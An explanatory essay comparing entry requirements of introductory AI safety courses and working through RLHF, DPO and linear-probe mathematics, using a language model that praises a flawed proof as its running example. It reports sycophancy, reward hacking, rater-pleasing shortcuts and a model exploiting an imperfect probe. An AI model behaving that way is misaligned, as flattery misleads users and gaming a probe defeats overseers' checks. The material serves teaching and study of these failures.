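# Technical prerequisites and mathematical depth in introductory AI safety courses

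## What introductory AI safety courses ask students to know

An AI safety course teaches students about preventing serious harm from AI systems. Universities run some of these courses for credit, and non-profits and student groups run others. Much of the teaching usually concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The subject attracts students of computer science, mathematics, law, policy and philosophy. Instructors disagree about what these students should know before the first class. Some admit anyone, while others want students to have experience with programming, probability, proofs, or deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers by adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error.

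Two courses show how far apart these positions are. The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught one of them, the graduate-level *CS 2881R*, at Harvard in autumn 2025. It requires "mathematical maturity" and proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, as well as machine learning at the level of an undergraduate course (Barak, 2025). Students should also be comfortable programming in Python and able to train a basic neural network. Someone with none of this background would need several university courses to qualify.

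BlueDot, a philanthropic startup that has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, runs a free 30-hour online course called *Technical AI Safety*. As of November 2026, it wants applicants to know the basics of how developers train language models, and tells them that its two-hour, self-paced AI Foundations course "will give you enough background".

Harvard expects several semesters of preparation and BlueDot expects two hours, but the courses involve different work. Harvard students attended thirteen lectures of nearly three hours each and carried out research projects. BlueDot's students read and write for two to three hours per unit, then discuss the material with about eight peers on a two-hour call. BlueDot also advertises the course to "technical people": researchers with a background in machine learning or mathematics, software engineers, and people early in their careers. It then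 adds "Apply anyway" for everyone else. Most of these technical people would already know much more than the two-hour minimum covers.

### The machine learning behind the dispute

A **neural network** is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results in many different combinations, and typically sets any negative total to zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output. In symbols, a layer turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of offsets. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand. In interpretability research, alignment researchers study the values passing between layers, called activations, because they can help explain behaviour that a model's answers leave unclear.

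**Gradient descent** is the procedure that sets the weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. They then compute how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly (the gradient), and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A model with a single weight w predicts w times its input. For the input 2 the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1, so the model predicts 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −16, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 raises w to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Real training repeats such steps across huge numbers of examples and weights. Alignment researchers use gradient descent to train models to behave as they want, and study it because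 it favours whatever lowers the loss, including unintended shortcuts.

Harvard's list includes empirical loss, which is the average error on the training examples, and population loss, which is the average error over all the cases a model could be given. A model can have a very low empirical loss and a high population loss. That gap is part of the reason people worry about systems that pass their tests and then misbehave in use.

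A **language model** is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run it over huge amounts of writing and use −log p as the loss, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. This quantity comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages, which sounds like the most exotic of Harvard's requirements but is used in everyday training.

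**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as good answers to users' questions. Alignment researchers fine-tune models to make them behave better and to build "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate fault so that researchers can study it.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by scoring its actions rather than giving it correct answers to copy. The score is called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. Alignment researchers use reinforcement learning to train models towards people's preferences. They also study how it goes wrong, especially through reward hacking,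 in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

Some courses rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In *CS 690S*, an alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, nine of the 24 sessions before the final presentations have "reinforcement learning" or its abbreviation in their titles (Niekum, 2026). Several of these cover inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. A student new to reinforcement learning has a lot to learn between the fourth session and the seventh.

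BlueDot combines two of these ideas when it says applicants should know that "the reward function for neural networks is optimized through gradient descent". A mathematician would understand that the weights change to raise the reward, but a newcomer could easily think that training changes the reward function itself, which usually stays fixed.

**Linear algebra** is the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers), and the expression Wx + b above uses both. A language model's activations at one point in a text form a vector with thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers look for directions among these vectors that correspond to something meaningful, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe measures how far an activation points in such a direction, and activation steering adds the direction to the activations to change what the model does.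 The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course taught by the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich in Toronto, spends two of its ten teaching weeks on this geometry and its uses. Principal component analysis, which is also on Harvard's list, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

### Required, recommended and tested

Entry conditions come in three kinds, which course pages don't always distinguish. A required prerequisite is knowledge or coursework a student must have to be admitted. *MS&E 318* (Udell, 2026), a Stanford course on constrained and safe AI, requires only optimization (the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints) at the level of either of two named courses.

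Some courses recommend background knowledge but don't check that students have it. Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping (2026) call earlier coursework in deep learning, statistical machine learning or language models "helpful" for *AI Safety*, their course at Tübingen. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* recommends one graduate course in machine learning and one course that studies agents. The second can be in economics or decision analysis, which is unusual because most lists name only computing and mathematics. Carnegie Mellon's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), which covers safety methods from control theory and machine learning, is open to graduate students and advanced undergraduates. It has "no strict prerequisites" but highly encourages familiarity with machine learning, optimization and probability.

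Harvard's AI safety course uses a programming exercise as an entry test. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) calls it "Homework Zero" and requires students to complete it to apply for a seat.

A stated prerequisite does not necessarily exclude students who haven't met it. In *Syllabus*, for a spring 2026 course on AI and humanity at the University of Virginia, Evans lists a first course in data structures and algorithms, with a grade of C- or better, as the "official prerequisite", but promises exceptions for interested students with "sufficient background in computing". Evans also lists an "unofficial prerequisite", the ability to read technical papers and discuss how decisions about programming and training affect people. This seems to be the real requirement, and a transcript would not show whether a student meets it.

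Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*, a week of teaching in October 2025, listed probability, optimization, deep learning fundamentals and Python as prerequisites. Any Oxford student could still attend the lectures, but the afternoon labs were open only to students in a particular doctoral programme.

At Harvard, the long list of prerequisites was one consideration among several in selecting students. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, a post by the head teaching fellow, describes selection by homework score, interest and background together. The course was labelled graduate-level but also took undergraduates. When it ran again in autumn 2026, the student note-takers whom Barak (2026) published included sophomores in computer science and statistics, and MS/MBA students, one of them a former machine learning engineer. These students may all have been prepared, since a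 sophomore in statistics may know plenty of probability, but readers can't infer who took the course from the level listed on the syllabus.

A course without formal prerequisites can still exclude most people. Niekum set none in spring 2026, only a long list of strong recommendations. For the autumn run, Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026), an entry in the catalogue UMass shares with neighbouring colleges, restricts enrolment to computer science graduate students, then repeats "no formal prerequisites" in capital letters. Those students have already had their preparation checked through their degree programme. A philosophy student who read only the words about prerequisites would wrongly think they could enrol.

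Courses can also select students on grounds that have little to do with technical knowledge. Harvard Law School's *Debates on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) requires an application and the instructors' permission. It starts with an intensive introduction to the technical side of AI to bring everyone to a common level.

Open courses rely on preparatory units, short blocks of machine learning before or at the start of a course, to provide that introduction. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by the student organisation MIT AI Alignment, begins with self-paced material on neural networks, transformers (the network design behind current language models) and backpropagation (the method for computing gradients layer by layer). CS 120, Stanford's introduction to AI safety, offers an optional recap of machine learning in the first week (Stanford,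 2025). Its instructor, Max Lamparth, has also taught an introduction to the subject as STS 10. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) writes in its list *Courses* that basic machine learning "helps but is not required" for STS 10.

STS 14/CS 134, the governance course that Lamparth taught with colleagues in winter 2025, is for "students from all backgrounds", but Stanford provides an optional recorded lecture on technical terms "that all students should understand". These include stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of examples), neural networks and fine-tuning. So the teachers of open courses still want their students to know this vocabulary, but they differ from Harvard on how deep the knowledge should go and whether students should arrive with it or learn it in the course.

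A few courses give no such list. *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026* (Pless, 2026) is open to graduate students from across the university and lets them approach its four large projects from a social, legal, scientific or computational side.

The table puts these courses in rough order of strictness, judged by what each one states.

| Course | What students should know | Status of the requirement | Source |
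|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | Proofs, probability, information theory, undergraduate machine learning, Python, training a basic neural network | Required, with an entry test | Barak |
| Stanford MS&E 318, winter 2026 | Optimization at the level of CME 307 or EE 364a | Required | Udell |
| Oxford AI Safety and Alignment, October 2025 | Probability, optimization, machine learning, deep learning fundamentals, Python | Listed as prerequisites; lectures open to all Oxford students | Oxford |
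| Virginia course on AI and humanity, spring 2026 | First course in data structures and algorithms, C- or better | Required, with exceptions | Evans |
| UMass CS 690S, spring and autumn 2026 | Programming, linear algebra, probability and statistics, multivariate calculus, graduate machine learning; in spring also some reinforcement learning | Strongly recommended; autumn places for graduate computer science students only | Niekum; Five Colleges |
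| Stanford MS&E338, no term given | One graduate machine learning course and one course on agents | Recommended | Stanford |
| Carnegie Mellon 16-886, spring 2026 | Sequential decision-making, machine learning, optimization, probability, Python or MATLAB | Encouraged; for graduates and advanced undergraduates | *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* |
| Tübingen AI Safety, summer 2026 | Deep learning, statistical machine learning or language models | "Helpful"; for master's students in machine learning, computer science or related fields | Abdelnabi and colleagues |
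| BlueDot Technical AI Safety, November 2026 | Basics of how language models are trained | Expected; a two-hour course is enough | BlueDot |
| Fields Institute and Toronto MAT1510, autumn 2026 | No formal prerequisites | Optional pre-reading | Fields Institute |
| Stanford CS 120, autumn 2025 | None stated | Optional machine learning recap | Stanford |
| MIT student group's reading course, spring 2026 | None stated | Self-paced machine learning unit | MIT AI Alignment |
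| Stanford STS 14/CS 134, winter 2025 | None; all backgrounds | Optional recorded lecture | Stanford |
| Harvard Law School, Debates on Frontier AI Governance, applications in autumn 2025 | None stated | Admission by application; technical introduction at the start | Harvard Law School |
| Trustworthy AI, spring 2026 | None stated | Open to graduate students across the university | Pless |

### Hard mathematics without an entry bar

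The Toronto course's formal entry requirements place it near the bottom of the table, with the reading group and the governance classes, but its content may be the most mathematical on the list. Liokumovich draws on statistics, learning theory, geometry, optimization, game theory and logic. In the second week, students learn about large-width limits, which describe how a network behaves as its layers grow without bound, and grokking, a network's sudden jump from memorising its training examples to handling new ones. The ninth week covers formal verification, which aims to prove that a system satisfies a specification. By December, each student should have a viable research project with something new in it, and the grade is based on it.

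The Fields Institute course is mathematical but has "no formal prerequisites", only some optional pre-reading. Registration is free for students of the sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars, with 60 places and the option of joining by video. The title and the list of weekly topics probably deter most people who lack the mathematics from signing up for the twelve weeks, as a prerequisite would. The course page lists Barak's lecture notes among those from "similar courses", although Barak's course does set prerequisites.

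Courses can also require more background than they use. Evans requires a programming course for a class on fairness, privacy, copyright, safety and economic disruption, but promises that no assignment will depend on machine learning knowledge. Harvard's prerequisites include proofs. In the Harvard (2025) course evaluation, one student answered the question about necessary background with "Anything?", while another thought strong programming and mathematics were necessary to understand the readings properly.

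For a prospective student, the assignments are often a better guide to what a course requires than its stated prerequisites. The MIT reading group sets no work outside its weekly meetings, so a gap in calculus matters little. Stanford's CS 120 accepts final projects ranging from experiments to literature reviews and policy recommendations, which Stanford says is to accommodate different backgrounds. Students in Stanford's MS&E338 can also write opinion or review papers, even though the course emphasizes formalizing ideas and recommends graduate machine learning. Programming counts for 60% of the grade in Niekum's UMass course, although the course states "no formal prerequisites". Homework in which students implement and evaluate machine learning algorithms counts for 20%, and a large programming project with a new idea and experimental results counts for 40%.

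## What each level of depth lets a student understand: two worked examples

An instructor can teach RLHF at three levels of depth. A one-sentence summary requires no mathematics. Going through the steps that developers follow requires one formula for probabilities. Writing down what the training maximises and working out what model would result requires logarithms and sums over probabilities, and takes longer to work through.

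Suppose a user shows a language model a mathematical proof that contains a mistake and asks whether it is right. The model could bluntly say no, patiently explain the mistake, or praise the proof. The praise would be flattering but wrong, and researchers call this kind of behaviour sycophancy.

### Level one: the story

People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A student who knows only this can see why flattery might arise. Some of the people comparing answers will enjoy being flattered, and others won't notice when a flattering answer is wrong. If enough of them choose flattering answers, training makes flattery more common.

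This does happen. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

The story also raises the question of whose preferences count, and students don't need calculus to see why that matters. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that this aligned the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to any broader notion of human values.

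But the story also makes it easy to guess wrongly about the method and assume that training the model to copy the preferred answers would be enough. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model of that name, reports that further fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the model's results on every evaluation task, while a method that also used the rejected answers improved them. The story can't explain this difference. BlueDot's interviews give some evidence on how much of the story students remember.

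### Level two: the procedure

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. With a reward model trained on these choices, about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language models. By 2022, OpenAI was training InstructGPT in three steps:

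1. Contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

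The reward model gives each answer a score r. The scores of two answers, A and B, predict which one people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

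The reward model's loss is −log p, as in pretraining, but p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

Suppose people choose the patient correction of the proof over the blunt one 73% of the time, and the praise over the patient correction 88% of the time. The gaps in score are then 1 and 2, so the reward model can give the blunt correction 0, the patient correction 1 and the praise 3. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

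A student who knows the procedure can see where the error enters. The praise scores 3 because people preferred it, so the reward model may have predicted their preferences perfectly. The student can then ask what instructions those people had and how they did the work. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The contractors had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some may have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

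InstructGPT's contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced the training data, but prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about the second ordering. The reward model was therefore trained on data that reflected slightly different priorities from its developers' own.

A single score also doesn't distinguish weak preferences from disagreement. A gap of 1 could mean that everybody leans slightly towards A, or that 73 people in 100 are certain of A and the other 27 are certain of B. People also make random mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that they choose at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no answer can have more than a 95% chance of being chosen, however high its score.

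Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistakes. They took questions in which the user suggests something false, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also tests current reward models for this bias and lists it as unsolved.

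So the error is common in reward models, though it affects a minority of questions. A student can't tell from the procedure how much flattery the error will cause in the trained model.

### Level three: the objective

Developers usually don't maximise the score alone, because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. When Ziegler and colleagues did maximise a score for positive sentiment without any restraint, the model wrote text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

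E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives it. In RLHF, "original" usually means the model after the first round of fine-tuning. E[r(y)] is the average score of the trained model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved:

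KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the logarithm is natural. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Swapping π and π_ref generally changes the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) explains that the order determines which model's answers the average covers. The penalty above averages over the trained model's own answers, which is convenient because training generates those anyway.

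Finding the best π takes a few lines. Both terms are averages over π, so they fit into one sum:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the sum equals

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The quantity in square brackets looks like a set of probabilities but doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its total over all answers, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

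With this definition, the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the original model, the scores and β. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So the best possible π is π*, usually written in shorthand as π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Ziegler and colleagues already stated this solution in 2019. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets it intuitively as Bayesian inference, in which the original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as evidence that updates them.

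For the proof, suppose that the original model gives the blunt correction with probability 0.70, the patient correction with probability 0.25 and the praise with probability 0.05. The scores are 0, 1 and 3 as before. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.09, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing by their total, 2.38, gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, so the praise goes from the least likely answer to the most likely.

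| β | Blunt correction | Patient correction | Praise | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| 0.25 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | 3.00 | 2.98 |

A student can check that the β = 1 row is a good compromise by subtracting each model's KL divergence from its average score. The original model has no KL penalty, so its total is just its average score, 0.40. A model that always praised the proof would score 3, but its KL divergence would be log 20, also about 3, so its total would be roughly zero. The mixture in the table does better than both, with a total of 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87.

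The table also shows how fast flattery grows as the penalty weakens. Training multiplies the odds of praise relative to a blunt correction by exp(3/β), which is 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. Halving β squares the multiplier, so a modest change to this one training setting can turn an occasional fault into the model's normal behaviour.

The result also depends on how often the original model praised the proof. If it had done so only once in a thousand times, training with the same scores would have raised the rate to just 1.4% at β = 1 and 13% at β = 0.5. The scores determine whether the optimisation increases or reduces flattery. If people had scored the praise at 0 instead of 3, training at β = 1 would have reduced its frequency from 5% to 3.5%.

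Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this and tested it by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model favoured agreement, flattery became more common as the number of answers grew. On the other questions it became rarer. (Readers of the paper should note that its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.)

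They also point out a problem that is hard to see without the formula. Suppose a model corrects its users 90% of the time, always with a score of 1, and agrees with them 10% of the time. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is especially charming and scores 3. Agreement averages only 0.3, so the reward seems to favour correction. At β = 2, training reduces agreement from 10% to about 8%. But at β = 1 agreement rises to 11%, and at β = 0.5 to 38%, because training makes the few charming answers much more common. A developer who tested only with a strong penalty, such as β = 2, would conclude that training reduces flattery.

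**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) is a training method that comes straight out of this derivation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For the proof at β = 1, the logarithms of the three ratios are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13, so the gaps between them are 1 and 2, the same as between the original scores. Developers can therefore put these log ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation shows that DPO, like a reward model, will learn a preference for flattery if people have one. A student who knows only the procedure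 might instead think that DPO avoids the reward model's errors.

### What the formula leaves out about real training

The formula gives the best result, but real training only moves towards it. Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so developers sample answers, score them and adjust the weights a little at a time. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with the exact solution and found a significant gap after two million samples, though longer training mostly closed it. They also found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the original model. In some experiments, instead of keeping β fixed, they adjusted it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence.

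Rare answers are a problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer that starts with zero probability stays there, whatever its reward, and that the probabilities of long answers can be astronomically small. Suppose the model could also give a brilliant reply to the proof, with a score of 5 but an original probability of one in a billion. At β = 1 the formula raises that to about six in a hundred million, and a run of two million samples would almost certainly never produce it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

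The formula also takes the scores as given. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. *ARMOR* (2026) reports experiments that continued training from the point where models started to get worse. The usual KL penalty wasn't enough to make that training both stable and productive.

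Current practice goes beyond InstructGPT's three steps. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million pairs of answers for preference training, and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models for different skills, then use their outputs to train one final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

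The formula applies less well to some of these stages. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Taken literally, the formula would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The experiment ran for only 30 training steps, which are unlikely to produce a change close to that size. Some large training runs have dropped the KL penalty. A program that checks sums doesn't reward flattery, but no such program exists for many of the things people ask chatbots, so developers also still train on preferences.

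### A shorter example from interpretability

A vector with two entries is enough to show how a linear probe works. Let the activity at some point in a model be h = (2, 1). Suppose that researchers have trained a probe to detect when the user is wrong, and that it has found the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The probe's score is

h · d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

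To remove this component, subtract 2.0·d from h:

(2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the probe no longer detects any sign that the user is wrong.

The probe's score of 2.0 doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it answers, though a student who has only heard that researchers "found a direction for user mistakes" will probably assume it does. Two models can have the same activity h but use it differently. In one, the next layer reads only the first entry, which drops from 2 to 0.8 when researchers remove the direction d. In the other, the next layer computes 0.8 times the first entry minus 0.6 times the second. The result is 1.0 both before and after the removal, so d has no effect on this layer. The probe's score is 2.0 in both models, so researchers need the intervention to distinguish them.

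Something similar may happen in real models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of Olmo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.59 to 0.51, but the accuracy of a probe reading the same information from the activations showed no clear trend. The information seems to have stayed readable while the model got worse at using it, although the paper notes that the lack of a trend doesn't prove the information stayed constant.

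An intervention is better evidence than a probe score because it tests whether changing the activity changes the answer. But it can still mislead. If the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere, removing one direction does nothing. The removal might also damage something unrelated, so a careful researcher compares the result with that of removing a random direction of the same size.

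Shapira and colleagues also discuss using a probe during RLHF to detect agreement with a user's false belief, and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the probe detects it. In the proof example, a penalty of about 2.63 at β = 1 would bring the praise back to its original 5%. They warn that training against an imperfect probe risks teaching the model to exploit the probe's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a false belief in a way the probe doesn't recognise.

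### What an adviser, a philosopher and an engineer would still lack

A **policy adviser** who knows the story can ask whose preferences a company used, but has no way to follow up if the company replies that it used "human feedback". An adviser who knows the procedure could ask for the instructions given to contractors, how often the contractors agreed, and how the reward model scores flattering answers. That adviser still could not judge a claim that a change to training was minor, since the change from β = 1 to β = 0.5 sounds minor. Knowing the objective would let the adviser judge the claim only if the company also disclosed its settings and the scale of its scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

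A **philosopher** who knows only the story might treat "what people prefer" as a single, well-defined thing. Learning the procedure would correct this, because the preference is a number fitted to the choices of particular people, and mild agreement and sharp division can produce the same number. The philosopher could still easily think the trained model seeks the highest reward. Learning the objective would correct that too, since at β = 1 even the ideal model gives the lowest-scoring answer 29% of the time. But the objective covers only the probabilities of answers. To make progress on whether the model has anything like a goal, the philosopher would need evidence about its internal workings and an understanding of the difference between a probe and an intervention.

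For a **research engineer**, the story is almost useless. The procedure is enough to run existing code, but not to diagnose strange results. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They would normally have expected gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest scores while keeping its text fluent. Their instructions told contractors to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. An engineer who knows the objective can see why the text stayed fluent even as its content became explicit.

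Harvard's students read the InstructGPT paper before their class on training language models, and Barak listed the Christiano, Ziegler and Rafailov papers as further resources. The Fields Institute course covers reward models, RLHF and DPO in its third week. An engineer who had mastered all of this would still lack experience with failed training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on a limited budget, praises Lambert's book but notes that books that build a method from scratch present an "idealized" version of it. The engineer would have to learn how to keep a run stable, notice when it has gone wrong, and work out whether the cause is the reward, the data or a bug.

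## The case for courses open to students without a technical background

Programme managers and recruiters at AI safety organisations, and civil servants who write rules for AI companies, will probably never have to debug a training run. Supporters of open courses think these people need to understand AI safety too, and that few of them will ever meet prerequisites like Harvard's.

### Jobs outside research

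Topaz, agucova and Bates write in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026) that AI safety organisations find generalists (programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders) harder to hire than researchers. They counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000–2,500 people in 2026, and about seven fellowships for everyone else, with around 300 places. An advert for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who are competent, committed to the mission and familiar enough with AI safety.

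An open course can make people familiar with AI safety, although it can't do much to make them competent. It can also reach people before they rule themselves out. If every visible route into the field goes through research, a gifted organiser with average research skills may apply for research fellowships, fail and leave. Meanwhile, organisations fill policy and management jobs with former researchers, whom the fellowships chose for their research skills.

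Employers can reasonably answer that a researcher can learn to manage people on the job, with practice and feedback, but few managers learn machine learning that way. This difference matters for anyone who has to decide which research to fund or stop, but much less for a press officer.

Beginners may also not be what organisations lack. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise juniors. More graduates of introductory courses wouldn't solve that.

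*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* describes a similar shortage of senior people outside research, based on seven interviews and a written reply. Several participants thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. One organisation had hired somebody with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, who picked up the background within weeks. A reader of the post was "pretty skeptical" that this could happen without a lot of individual mentoring. The post's authors are trying to move into generalist jobs themselves and acknowledge that this inclines them to see a gap.

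If the participants are right, a short open course suits an experienced manager very well. The argument is weaker for an undergraduate, who would finish the same course with the background knowledge but still lack the experience that employers find scarce.

### People who govern AI

Legislators and officials make decisions about AI whether or not they have studied it. Shields and Eje (2026), in *Report Release*, describe a Rutgers project that updated a database of US state legislators with backgrounds in science, technology and health care. Very few of these legislators had a background in AI. Shields and Eje recommend encouraging more scientists to run for office and building technical knowledge among legislative staff. Only the recommendation about staff creates much demand for courses open to students without a technical background.

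Britain has a similar gap. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the public sector, cited a 2025 government review that found only 6% of public sector staff had a background in digital technology or data. The figure for local government was 2%. Another participant complained that a policy on responsible AI use was "full of IT jargon".

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), 54% of respondents did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. The surveys date from 2022 and 2023, however, when most respondents thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

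These people won't take a semester of deep learning to fill the gap. The agenda of Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests how much time they can spare. The boot camp offered congressional staff 15 sessions over three days in August, all but one an hour long. One hour each went to computing power and chips, safe and robust AI, and agents. One of the two experts in the safety session was Sanmi Koyejo, who also helped teach STS 14/CS 134, Stanford's open governance course. Stanford HAI's *2025 Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2025) warns that policy analysts easily "get lost in the technical details".

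A ten-week open course provides much more technical teaching than three days can, and a university can offer it to future staff before their jobs leave them no time for it. *From Trust to Truth* (2025), a set of policy recommendations from research on fact-checking in Germany and Ukraine, goes further and proposes master's programmes in AI and computer science that would have lower technical requirements for graduates in law, political science and administration. Some of these graduates could then mediate between researchers and government.

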